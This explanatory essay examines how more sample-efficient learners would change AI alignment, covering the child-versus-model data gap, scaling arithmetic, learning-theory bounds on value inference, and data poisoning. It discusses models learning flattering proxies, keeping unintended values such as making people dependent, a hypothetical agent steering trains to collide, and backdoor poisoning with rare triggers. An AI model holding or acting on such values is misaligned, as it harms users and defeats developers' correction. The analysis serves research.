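# How more sample-efficient learners would change the alignment problem

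## What sample efficiency is, and how far machines trail children

Sample efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Children need far fewer than large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train the largest of these models on tens of thousands of childhoods' worth of text.

The difference matters for AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, because developers teach a model how to behave largely the same way they teach it everything else, with examples. A system that learned from only a handful of examples might grasp what its developers meant much sooner, but it might also pick up a bad lesson just as fast.

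### The terms

A waiter on his first day brings the bill before the guests ask for it, and the manager stops him. The waiter is sample-efficient at this task if he learns from that one correction, but not if he needs forty. Most people need only one, because they have eaten in restaurants and know that guests dislike being hurried. That background is the waiter's prior. A prior is what a learner favours before it sees the examples at hand, whether innate, built in or learned earlier.

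Eventually the waiter faces a case the manager never mentioned, such as a family with a tired toddler who would be glad of an early bill. His generalisation is how he behaves in cases that were not among the examples. He may get it wrong, because the one correction fits several rules, including "let guests linger" and "never approach a table unasked". This is called underdetermination, which means that different rules fit everything the learner has seen so far.

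Language models learn in three main ways. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. This corresponds to the waiter's whole life before the job. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, much as weeks of drill change a waiter's habits. In-context learning uses examples in the prompt, the text a user gives the model, and doesn't change the weights. It is like a card by the till with instructions that the waiter follows for one evening and forgets by morning.

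Four questions about a faster learner bear on alignment:

- Would it pick up the intended values? Inferring what people want, or which norms they hold, from examples, feedback or explanations is value learning.
- How easily could bad data corrupt it? An attacker who puts chosen bad examples among the training data is practising data poisoning.
- How much human work would it take to label, teach, check and correct the system? That work is the oversight burden.
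- How well could anyone say in advance what the system will do where nobody has tested it? This is behavioural predictability.

### The size of the gap

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the gap at close to a million-fold in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). A person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million words over the roughly 100,000 waking hours before adulthood. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The ratio of tokens to words is 50,000 for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 for 100 trillion, and it reaches a million only at 200 trillion.

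Open models with known corpus sizes fall inside that range. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. These are 74,000 to 200,000 times Patel's figure of 200 million words. The essay places a 12-year-old's 100 million words "roughly four orders of magnitude" below a frontier corpus, but the corpus sizes it lists are more than five orders of magnitude larger.

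All these ratios are flawed because sample efficiency compares learners at the same level of performance, and an adult and a frontier model do not perform at the same level. Some of the model's extra text went toward learning dozens of languages, case law and the documentation of obscure software, and no person knows all of that.

A cleaner comparison gives children and machines the same amount of language and compares what they produce. Michael C. Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, made this comparison in an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, reported in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). He said toddlers start to produce sentences after taking in around 10 to 30 million words, whereas training GPT-2 on 30 million words yields "a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid". This is an expert's remark without an accompanying experiment,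 and GPT-2 dates from 2019. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the essayist Gwern argues instead that networks learn about as well as people from small data when the comparison is narrow and fair, citing work on child-sized training sets, including those of the BabyLM competition. Gwern finds it puzzling that networks nonetheless need so much data to become generally capable.

The gap extends beyond language. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from roughly 18 years of recorded human play and then about 13,300 years of games against itself before reaching the top rank. According to the LessWrong essay, a person can become competitive in well under a year.

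### The dispute over its causes

The same essay argues that most of the gap disappears when the comparison is fair. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent most of two decades learning to see, move and anticipate other people, while the network in the comparison often starts from random weights. The essay's best evidence is an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who removed the cues people rely on from a simple platform video game. They drew meaningful objects as plain blocks, added distractors and hid which ladders worked. When they masked the main object cues together, the time people took to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty, and their exploration became close to random. Removing most of these cues barely affected a learning program that the researchers tested on a smaller game, since it had never used them.

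So prior knowledge makes adults fast at new games. The experiment leaves open how they came by that knowledge so cheaply.

Evolution is one possible explanation for children's sample efficiency. Patel objects that the human genome is too small to store a trained brain, since it holds about three gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 percent codes for proteins, whereas the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution more probably found good settings for learning and good loss functions, the measures of error that learning tries to reduce. The genome's size limits how much knowledge can be innate, but a strong innate prior could still fit, because a few compact rules about what to attend to and what feels rewarding could steer a lifetime of learning.

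Another difference is that children hear words while they watch, touch and move. The essay estimates that a 12-year-old's retinas have sent the brain about fifteen times the information in a frontier text corpus. Patel points to blind and deaf people, who lack much of this sensory input but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million words. Gwern adds that raw bit rates mean little, since most of what the eye sends from moment to moment is redundant. The essay's estimate doesn't account for the redundancy of visual experience over longer periods, which is the weakest part of its case.

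Patel's hardest point to answer is that models still learn new skills slowly after pretraining. If starting from nothing were the whole problem, a pretrained model should need little training to learn a new skill, as an educated adult does. Instead, Patel writes, each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write example solutions and grading rubrics, and a common training method has the model attempt every task hundreds to thousands of times, where a student might work a textbook problem once or twice. The LessWrong essay offers evidence on the other side, noting that a frontier model can use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading the documentation once. Both observations can be true because they concern different mechanisms. The model learns the interface quickly in context, without changing its weights, while the slower training Patel describes changes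 the weights and has a lasting effect. Machines trail people most in this lasting kind of learning.

The essay's other main explanation is that brains rehearse. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside that model, so it can learn a lot from a little real experience. One such program, EfficientZero V2, beats the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play at each. On nine others people still beat every program in the comparison, mostly in games with rare rewards or large mazes to explore. A commenter under the essay doubts that rehearsal should count as efficiency. If AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, had needed only 100 real games and had played its other 40 million "in its head", the commenter would still care about the 40 million. Whether rehearsal counts depends on which resource is scarce. For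 alignment that is usually human examples and human attention, so a learner that needs few of those and a lot of computation still counts as sample-efficient.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI whose views the essay set out to rebut, replied in the comments with a test that holds data fixed. A known general learning algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours of driving. Byrnes holds that no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a human, because this would be so much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing that somebody would already have done it. The essay's author put the chance at perhaps 60 percent that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person, given more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer and about two years of varied real driving,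 far more than Byrnes's 30 hours. The author also agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, so the two sides are closer than the essay's title suggests. Priors explain much of the gap on single skills, and something about the learning itself explains the rest.

### What bigger models could contribute

Brain size is the one proposed cause that allows a calculation. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, and the LessWrong essay, treating a synapse as one parameter (one adjustable weight), makes it about fifteen times the rumoured size of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Larger models need less data to reach the same result. A formula from the "Chinchilla" paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) gives an idea of how much less:

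L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The A term is the error added by having a finite model, and the B term is the error added by having finite data. The paper's original exponents are a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

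Training compute grows roughly as N times D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when a·A/N^a equals b·B/D^b, which makes the model term (A/N^a) 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term (B/D^b). If the data term is 1, the two sum to 1.82. As the number of parameters grows without limit, the model term approaches zero, so the data term can rise to 1.82 with the loss unchanged. Since the data term varies as D^(−0.28), the number of tokens needed falls by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

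Patel estimates that making a model infinitely large would cut the data it needs by a factor of about ten, and concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. The arithmetic supports him. The lowest estimate of the gap is a factor of 50,000, and an infinitely large model would still leave a factor of nearly 6,000. A model fifteen times larger, which is the size of a brain on the essay's figures, would cut the data needed about fourfold. The result hardly depends on the exact constants. If both exponents were one third, an infinitely large model would cut the data eightfold, and both would have to be as low as 0.064 for the reduction to reach 50,000. The starting point matters more. Developers often train small models on more data than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model trained on ten times the recommended amount, the reduction could be about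 29-fold.

The formula describes one family of networks learning from ordinary text, and extrapolating it to infinite size goes far beyond the training runs it is based on. It can rule out size as the main reason today's designs trail children, but it doesn't predict what a different design might do.

### Where things stood in late 2026

Recent progress in pretraining has come mostly from better data and less from better learners. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired open model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each year, and trained the combinations at small scale. Better datasets cut the computation needed to reach a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The study measured savings in computation, not data, and large models may behave differently, but a factor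 of 3.7 in six years is small compared with the gap of tens of thousands between machines and children.

Pretraining loss then began to fall faster. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster.

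Greater data efficiency could produce such a bend, but so could several other things. In the Chinchilla formula, loss falls when a developer adds parameters, adds tokens or finds a learner with better constants. The chart plots loss against release date, so it doesn't show which of these changed. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then used its spare computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) notes a pattern that fits this explanation: loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it himself.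 In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published that company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), and it also plots loss over time. Answering the question about data would take a plot of loss against tokens seen.

Some methods get more out of a fixed body of text. Yang and colleagues (2025), whose work the LessWrong essay describes, trained a model to write new documents from related pairs in its own corpus. Adding these documents to the training mix produced up to roughly 60 percent of the improvement that twenty times more original text would have brought. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on synthetic grid patterns that contain no language, and it then learned from real text about one and a half times as fast. These gains may add up, but each is small compared with the whole gap between machines and children.

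The larger hope is that AI will find a more sample-efficient learning algorithm. Patel describes the laboratories' plan as automating AI research first and leaving sample efficiency to the automated researchers. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research group Forethought, argues that this could work. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same learning algorithm can master both. An algorithm that AI systems invented inside a data centre should likewise carry over to real jobs, and it would need no more examples than a person does. Forethought expects AI to remain a weak learner by human standards until late in that process.

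This is how Patel could change his mind about timing and keep his view of the gap. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, mainly because of its progress in mathematics and what that implies for AI research. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still held that models lack basic learning capabilities and that this makes them less productive. If he and Forethought are right, a sample-efficient learner will arrive after AI systems have taken over much of AI research, and people may have little time to study it before someone uses it.

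### Two scenarios

What such a learner would mean for alignment depends heavily on how much data its developers give it.

Developers might still train a more sample-efficient learner on trillions of tokens and all the human feedback they now collect. It would learn more from each page and become far more capable than current models. It would also have seen an enormous variety of human wishes and norms, so fewer wrong rules would fit everything it had seen. But nobody could read all its training text. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 300,000 working years to read ten trillion words.

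Developers might instead train such a learner to roughly today's level of ability on much less data, something like a childhood's worth of language. One person could read 200 million words in under seven working years, and a team of eighty could do it in about a month, so developers could in principle check every page. They might not bother, since the learner Forethought imagines works from messy data gathered in a few months. With less text, each bad page would also make up a larger share of what the system learned from, and more wrong rules would fit the evidence, so what the system learned would depend more on its prior.

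A developer could also combine the two by pretraining a model on trillions of tokens and then teaching it how to behave with a few dozen examples. In-context learning already works somewhat like this, and so would a system that kept learning from its users after release. Such a system would have learned a lot about people in general but would have very little evidence about what its developers wanted.

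## Theory: with few examples, the prior decides what is learned

A learner with little evidence about what its developers want must fill in the rest from its prior. Learning theory gives a way to calculate how much the prior has to supply.

### How a prior saves examples

Suppose a learner starts with a finite set H of candidate rules, and the intended rule is one of them. The learner sees n random situations, each with the right answer, and adopts a rule that fits them all. A rule that fails in more than a fraction ε of situations fits all n examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). H contains fewer than |H| such bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below |H|·e^(−εn). To keep that chance under δ, it is enough to have

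n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε

Theorists call this kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC. With probability 1 − δ, the learner's rule fails in at most a fraction ε of situations like those it trained on.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs about 7,230 examples if there are 2^100 candidate rules and about 990 if there are 2^10. Each halving of the candidate set reduces the number needed by about 69, so a prior that narrows 2^100 rules to 2^10 reduces it by more than 6,200. Some learners are also inefficient because they waste information in their examples. But even a learner that wastes nothing has only its prior to choose between rules that agree on every example it has seen.

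Narrowing the set of rules is safe only if the intended rule is kept. A random selection of 2^10 rules from 2^100 would include it with probability 1 in 2^90, so whoever narrows the set must already know something about the intended rule. If the prior has excluded it, a long run of examples will usually expose the mistake, because eventually no remaining rule fits. After only a few examples, some wrong rules may still fit. For instance, if 1,024 wrong rules answered yes-or-no questions at random, about 32 of them would fit five examples.

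Most real learners favour some rules over others but exclude few. If such a learner picks the highest-weighted rule that fits the examples, the same bound applies with ln(1/P) in place of ln|H|, where P is the weight the prior gives the intended rule. A weight of 2^−10 again means about 990 examples, and a weight of 2^−100 about 7,230. The weights must add up to one, so a prior that reduces the number of examples needed to learn some values increases the number needed for others.

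### Two rules that disagree at one table in a hundred

Suppose the restaurant manager wants the new waiter to bring the bill when guests are ready to leave. The waiter might instead learn to bring it when guests ask. This second rule is a proxy, meaning that it usually gives the same answer as the intended one. The two rules agree at 99 tables in 100, because guests who are ready to leave usually ask. They disagree at the remaining table, where the parents of a tired toddler want to leave but can't catch the waiter's eye.

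The manager demonstrates the right moment at tables picked at random. The chance that n tables include no such family is 0.99^n, which is 95 percent for five tables and 0.7 percent for 500. Until the waiter sees such a family, both rules fit everything he has seen, so he follows the one he favoured at the start.

| Random tables shown | Chance that no table separates the rules | Chance of learning the proxy, if half of such waiters favour it | Chance of learning the proxy, if one in ten favours it |
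| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 95% | 48% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 61% | 30% | 6% |
| 300 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.07% |

The waiter's prior almost entirely determines the outcome after five tables but hardly matters after 500. For five tables to be as reliable as 500 are when half the waiters favour the proxy, only about one waiter in 290 could favour it.

The manager could also walk the waiter over to the family. That one table is enough, whereas it takes 299 random tables to have a 95 percent chance of including such a family. Choosing examples helps with large sets of rules too. A teacher who could always find a case that splits the remaining rules in half would need 100 cases for 2^100 rules and 10 for 2^10. Such cases may not exist, and the teacher has to guess which wrong rules the learner is considering. A manager who never imagined that the waiter might wait to be asked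 would not think to use the family with the toddler as an example. The manager can guess fairly well with a human waiter because they have similar priors, but guessing is harder with a machine that learns in its own way. A learner that knows how its teacher chooses examples can also draw conclusions from what the teacher left out, as in the "size principle" that psychologists use to explain children's word learning.

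A more efficient learner loses nothing if it still gets all 500 tables. The 0.7 percent chance that the family never appears depends on the tables, not the waiter, and a more efficient waiter will learn at least as much from the family when it does appear. The danger is that the manager stops at five tables because the service already looks right. Few managers would ask for more, since by then a waiter with the proxy succeeds at 99 percent of tables.

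A 1 percent failure rate may be tolerable in a waiter, who serves whoever arrives, but it is more dangerous in an agent that seeks out the situation it values most. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) modelled a finite world in which training guarantees only that the agent and its human designers disagree about at most a fraction β of the possible states. They call the agent's values catastrophic if enough optimisation leads to the state people consider worst. When people rate no state as perfect, catastrophic values can meet this guarantee if β allows disagreement about even one state.

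Their example is a railway junction with two switches and so four settings. People rate the best setting 0.9 and the one that makes two trains collide 0. An agent that agrees about the other three settings but rates the collision 1.0 will steer the trains into each other. With seven switches there are 128 settings, so a disagreement rate of 1 percent allows one such error. The theorem shows that some of the values that pass are catastrophic, but not how often training would produce them. In the model, more disagreement is also tolerable when people rate more states as perfect. Still, the PAC bound counts failures in randomly drawn situations, while a powerful agent influences which situations it faces.

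### Behaviour alone doesn't reveal values

In the restaurant example, enough examples will include a table that separates the rules, but when a learner infers values from behaviour, there may be no case that separates one set of values from another.

Suppose a chess player moves her queen to a square where a pawn can take it. Most onlookers would say that she wants to win and overlooked the pawn, but other explanations also fit. She may plan perfectly and have wanted to make exactly that move, along with every other move she has ever made. She may want nothing and move out of fixed habit. Or she may want to lose but plan so badly that she usually wins. Watching more of her games doesn't show which explanation is right, because each can be made to fit any move.

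Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made this precise. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour is the policy π = p(R), and an observer has to work out both p and R from π. Even an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation can't rule out any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever R is. Acting on the wrong guess can do great harm. Whatever the observer does, the loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour is at least half the worst possible loss.

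The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair (p, R). Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce π, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of π. The explanation by habit comes close to that minimum, since it consists of π plus an empty reward function. So does the explanation that the player wanted each move for its own sake. The explanation people believe is longer, because it has to divide π into sensible wants and a particular set of human failings. Reversing that explanation, by replacing R with −R and using a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever it receives, adds only two minus signs. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the first two explanations and can barely distinguish wanting to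 win from wanting to lose.

Part of this argument is informal. Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They argue that no "reasonable" language has this property. The designer would have to know which explanation was sensible, and so would be writing the missing assumptions into the language.

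The priors that could help are about people. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions and point out that humans must share some of them, since people often agree on who is behaving irrationally. Plausible examples are that people mostly choose well when a choice is easy, that regret is a sign of a mistake, and that what people say they want is evidence of what they want. Even the last assumption can't be learned from behaviour alone, because speech is behaviour too. Without it, a learner could explain away a chess player saying "I wanted to win" as easily as it could explain away the player losing a queen.

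Language models are pretrained on a great deal of text in which people judge one another by such assumptions, and can probably apply them when asked. Researchers have begun to test whether a handful of examples would also get a model to act on them, using midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model is trained on documents about how it should behave. A system could also be sample-efficient because it has excellent priors about physics or programming, yet have no useful assumptions about human motives. It would learn new skills from a few examples but be no better than other learners at inferring what the chess player wants.

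### When simplicity outweighs the evidence

A preference for simple rules can do harm even where the evidence favours the intended rule. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, show how, with a theory of Bayesian learning called singular learning theory. They compare a simple, misaligned solution with a complex, aligned one that fits the data slightly better. Leaving out smaller terms, the learner prefers the simple solution as long as

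n/ln n < Δλ/Δℓ

Δλ is how much more complex the aligned solution is, on a scale the theory defines, and Δℓ is how much lower its average loss is.

In the waiter example, suppose the proxy incurs one unit of loss at each table where it fails, so that Δℓ averages 0.01, and suppose Δλ is 10. The learner then prefers the proxy until n reaches about 9,100, by which time it has seen about 91 toddlers. The waiter needed only one because he dropped any rule that failed once. A learner that allows for noisy examples can see dozens of failures before it switches to a more complicated rule. If the prior made the intended rule simple, Δλ would be smaller and the learner would switch sooner.

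The values of Δλ and Δℓ are only illustrative, and the formula holds for large n. Developers also train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, rather than by Bayesian updating. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment, by Carroll and colleagues (2025), in which small transformers went through a similar sequence. They first approached a simpler solution that generalised, then settled on a more complex one that had memorised the training data. A bias toward simplicity helps when the intended rule is simple, but there is little reason to expect that of human values, which have many exceptions.

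### Does efficiency carry over to alignment?

Writers on LessWrong disagree about whether sample efficiency would itself help with alignment. One side comes from a comment on the post *the bitter lesson is wrong*. The post's author had translated Korean songs while knowing almost no Korean, using Google Translate as a dictionary and asking what a person would be likely to say in a song, and found the results far better than Google's own. The commenter took this as a sign that sample efficiency and sound behaviour in new situations are the same property. An efficient learner can bridge wider gaps between its examples, so it should also extrapolate further beyond them before its behaviour breaks down. The commenter sees alignment as the extreme case, in which a system must extrapolate without limit, but concedes that the analogy has a weakness, since AlphaZero became good at Go without outside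 examples but had nothing to stay aligned with.

Gwern takes a similar position in the openly speculative essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. It proposes training enormous networks at very high learning rates on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets. Gwern conjectures that such networks would generalise as people do, resist inputs designed to fool them, and be "aligned & safe for the right reasons".

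Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, makes the opposing case in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026). Bushnaq accepts that capable models keep acting smart in new situations but denies that they will keep acting aligned for the same reason. The first argument is that training rewards general ability more reliably than good values. General ability lowers almost any loss, so a model gains some of it even in a botched training environment. If developers mean to train a model on weather records and load Spanish Wikipedia by accident, the model still learns something. But human raters may reward agreeableness over sincerity, and then a truly sincere model scores worse than a flatterer.

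Bushnaq's second argument is that after training, a model will correct its false beliefs but has no similar reason to correct unintended values. If it has picked up the false idea that answers to logarithm problems start with a 2, a calculation will eventually fail, perhaps causing a simulated bridge to fall down, and the model will trace the error and correct it. If it has picked up a wish to make people dependent on it, nothing fails as a result, and the model judges the wish by its current values, which include the wish. Similarly, evolution gave humans a desire for sex because it led to children, but humans invented condoms and feel no urge to correct the discrepancy. Nate Soares had predicted in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that alignment would fail to generalise once capabilities did.

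The restaurant example can test both positions. Suppose two waiters have each seen the same five ordinary tables. One has concluded that guests should get the bill when they are ready, and the other that they should get it when they ask. Both reached a 99 percent success rate after those five examples, so they are equally sample-efficient on any test at ordinary tables, but only one will help the family. The commenter's claim therefore holds only if the measure of performance includes the rare cases that matter, and in that case it is nearly true by definition.

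We can test Bushnaq's position by supposing that the manager makes a systematic mistake. Whenever the waiter brings an unrequested bill to tired parents, the manager sees only that nobody asked for it and scolds him. Waiting on 500 tables is then worse training than waiting on five, because 500 tables include five such families on average, and the waiter learns the proxy from each scolding. An efficient waiter learns the wrong lesson from the first. His skill at carrying plates is safer, because he learns from dropping soup whatever the manager says.

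A capable model might recognise that developers had misjudged a training example. To act on that, it would have to care about what the developers really want, and Bushnaq replies that they would first have to instil that goal cleanly enough for it to dominate. This reply is sound, but sample efficiency can still help. Developers who need five examples instead of 500 can spend a hundred times as long on each, and might consult the people affected. This gives them a chance to find such errors, but does not correct the ones they miss.

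The limited direct evidence also counts against treating the two properties as one. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied three language tasks across 14 datasets. They made models more sample-efficient in three ways (enlarging them, changing how they were adapted to the task, and pretraining them on more data), then measured accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data. Greater efficiency went with greater robustness for some tasks and methods but not for others, and on individual datasets the less efficient model was sometimes more robust. The study measured accuracy, not values, and its models are now old, but it shows that more efficient models can fail to be more robust even where, on Bushnaq's view, generalisation should be easiest.

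### Predicting the mistakes

The example of the two waiters with identical records also shows why it is hard to predict what a system will do. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that two neural networks can perform equally well in training but compute their answers in different ways and behave differently in new situations. They conclude that testing alone cannot give enough assurance, and that researchers need to understand how training data shapes a network's internal structure.

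Counting mistakes is another way to measure predictability. Suppose a learner answers one question at a time and hears the right answer after each. If it always gives the answer predicted by most of the rules that fit the answers so far, every mistake eliminates at least half of those rules, so it makes at most 100 mistakes with 2^100 rules and 10 with 2^10. Often another strategy can guarantee fewer mistakes. The smallest number that any strategy can guarantee is called the Littlestone dimension of the set of rules, after the computer scientist Nick Littlestone.

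*Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) applies this to language models that learn in context. It treats each possible response as a rule that determines which tokens belong in it, and counts a mistake wherever the model departs from the safest response it could give. The best guarantee on the number of mistakes is then the Littlestone dimension of the set of safe responses. Earlier work in complexity theory showed that, under a common assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, no fast algorithm can compute this dimension or even approximate it to within a constant factor. Spelda and Stritecky infer that nobody can predict how many mistakes a model will make on a forbidden request. They see this as an advantage because attackers can't calculate the number either.

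The inference is weaker than it sounds, because the hardness result only rules out a fast method that would find the worst case, even to within a constant factor, for every possible set of rules. Developers can manage without one. The majority argument gives an easily calculated ceiling, although it may be far too high, and random testing can estimate the average. If a model passes about 300 randomly chosen tests without a failure, a developer can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than 1 percent of such cases. Attackers don't need the Littlestone dimension either, because they can work by trial and error. The paper cites automated searches that find prompts to defeat a model's safeguards.

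However, random tests, like random examples, rarely include the cases where the rules differ. Five random tests would miss the waiter's error 95 percent of the time. A developer who knew which rules a learner's prior left open could choose better tests. If only two rules were left, one table with a tired toddler would be enough to show which one the waiter had learned.

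## Theory: how much one bad example can move a fast learner

One bad lesson, such as the manager's mistaken scolding, moves the waiter less if he has had many other lessons or started with firm views.

### The weight of one example

Suppose the waiter wants to know how many minutes guests like to stay after dessert. He starts with a guess m, which he trusts as much as he would trust k observed tables. He then hears about n tables, with times x₁ to xₙ, and takes the weighted average:

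(k·m + x₁ + … + xₙ)/(k + n)

Each table has a weight of 1/(k + n). Suppose guests actually like to stay 20 minutes, and a spiteful colleague reports 120 minutes for one table. The lie raises the waiter's estimate by 100/(k + n) minutes. With a weak prior of k = 2, that is 8.3 minutes if he has heard about ten tables and 0.6 seconds if he has heard about 10,000.

A strong prior also protects him. With k = 90, the lie moves his estimate by only one minute even if he has heard about just ten tables. But a strong prior makes a wrong guess equally hard to change. If he starts out believing in 40 minutes, he needs 9k honest reports to get within two minutes of the truth, which is 18 reports for k = 2 and 810 for k = 90. The formula treats poison and correction the same way, since both are examples that disagree with the prior. A developer who relies on a strong prior to resist poison will find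 the system harder to correct with examples.

Ten examples are few enough for someone to check them all. At two minutes each, that takes 20 minutes, while 10,000 examples would take one person about eight working weeks. But checking only helps if the bad example looks bad to the checker, and the manager would have approved his own mistaken scolding.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of bad documents an attacker needs barely grows with the size of the training set. By the formula above, it should grow a lot, since the colleague would need more than 800 lies to shift an average of 10,000 tables as far as one lie shifts an average of ten. But many such attacks plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Ordinary text almost never contains the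 trigger, so there are few clean examples to average the bad documents against. In the formula, n should therefore count only the examples that bear on the question, and for a rare question that number can be close to zero in a dataset of any size.

### Why good learners trust single examples

Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner can lose accuracy by ignoring what it has seen only once. In his model, the data contains many kinds of case, and knowing the right label for some kinds may help little with the others. A few kinds are common and a great many are rare, but the rare ones together make up much of the data. The learner doesn't know how common each kind is. A kind it has seen once in n examples may have a frequency of around 1/n, and so be likely to come up again, or it may be so rare that it will hardly ever recur. The learner can't tell which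 from one example, so if it ignores the extremely rare kinds, it also ignores the useful ones.

The theorem puts a price on this:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + f × (expected number of cases seen once that the learner gets wrong)

Here f is the average true frequency of a case that has appeared exactly once. Feldman calculates the added error for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common case has a frequency proportional to 1/i, with N = n = 50,000. About 17 percent of the examples then appear only once, and f is about 0.47/n. Getting all of them wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or 8 percentage points of error. With ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses on these cases is right a tenth of the time, so its error is about 7 points above the optimal error of about 15 percent.

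If a learner has only 500 examples from the same distribution, about 57 percent of them are one-offs, according to the formula. It still loses about 8 points if it doesn't fit them. A learner with little data therefore loses about as much by ignoring single examples as one with more data, but it has no second example to confirm more than half of what it has seen.

Feldman also defined a measure of how much a learner memorises example i:

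mem(i) = P(it gives example i's label after training with i) − P(it gives that label after training without i)

The measure, which also applies to false labels, is near zero when the other examples already imply the label and near one when the learner knows the label only from that example. Feldman extends the theorem to data with some false labels and finds that the learner should still memorise a one-off label if that label is more likely to be right than any other. An attacker can exploit this by attaching a false label to a rare case. If the waiter has served only one family with a tired toddler, and his manager scolded him for bringing them the bill, that scolding is all he knows about such families.

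Image classifiers behave roughly as the theory predicts. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020), the researchers trained 2,000 models on random 70 percent portions of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and compared models trained with and without a given picture. About 32 percent of the pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest, but the memorised pictures helped accuracy more than random ones did even though they included mislabelled and odd examples. For 1,298 of the 50,000 test pictures, exactly one training picture had a large effect on whether the models classified the test picture correctly.

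Learners with few examples may also have to memorise more than labels. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) studied the task of telling a cluster of points from random background in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*. An accurate learner that sees one example of 10,000 measurements must retain on the order of 10,000 bits about it that are irrelevant to the task. With 100 such examples, the total falls to around 100 bits. In this task, only more data can reduce such memorisation without losing accuracy.

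### Limiting how far an example can pull

One compromise, called clipping, is to use every example but limit its influence. If the waiter counts every stay of more than an hour as an hour, the lie about 120 minutes does less harm, but he also underestimates the stay of the wedding party that really was there for three hours. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) calculates the best limit in a simplified regression model. The chance that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), so a small q means that extreme examples are common and carry much of the signal. An attacker controls a fraction η of the examples and pushes each in proportion to the clipping limit c.

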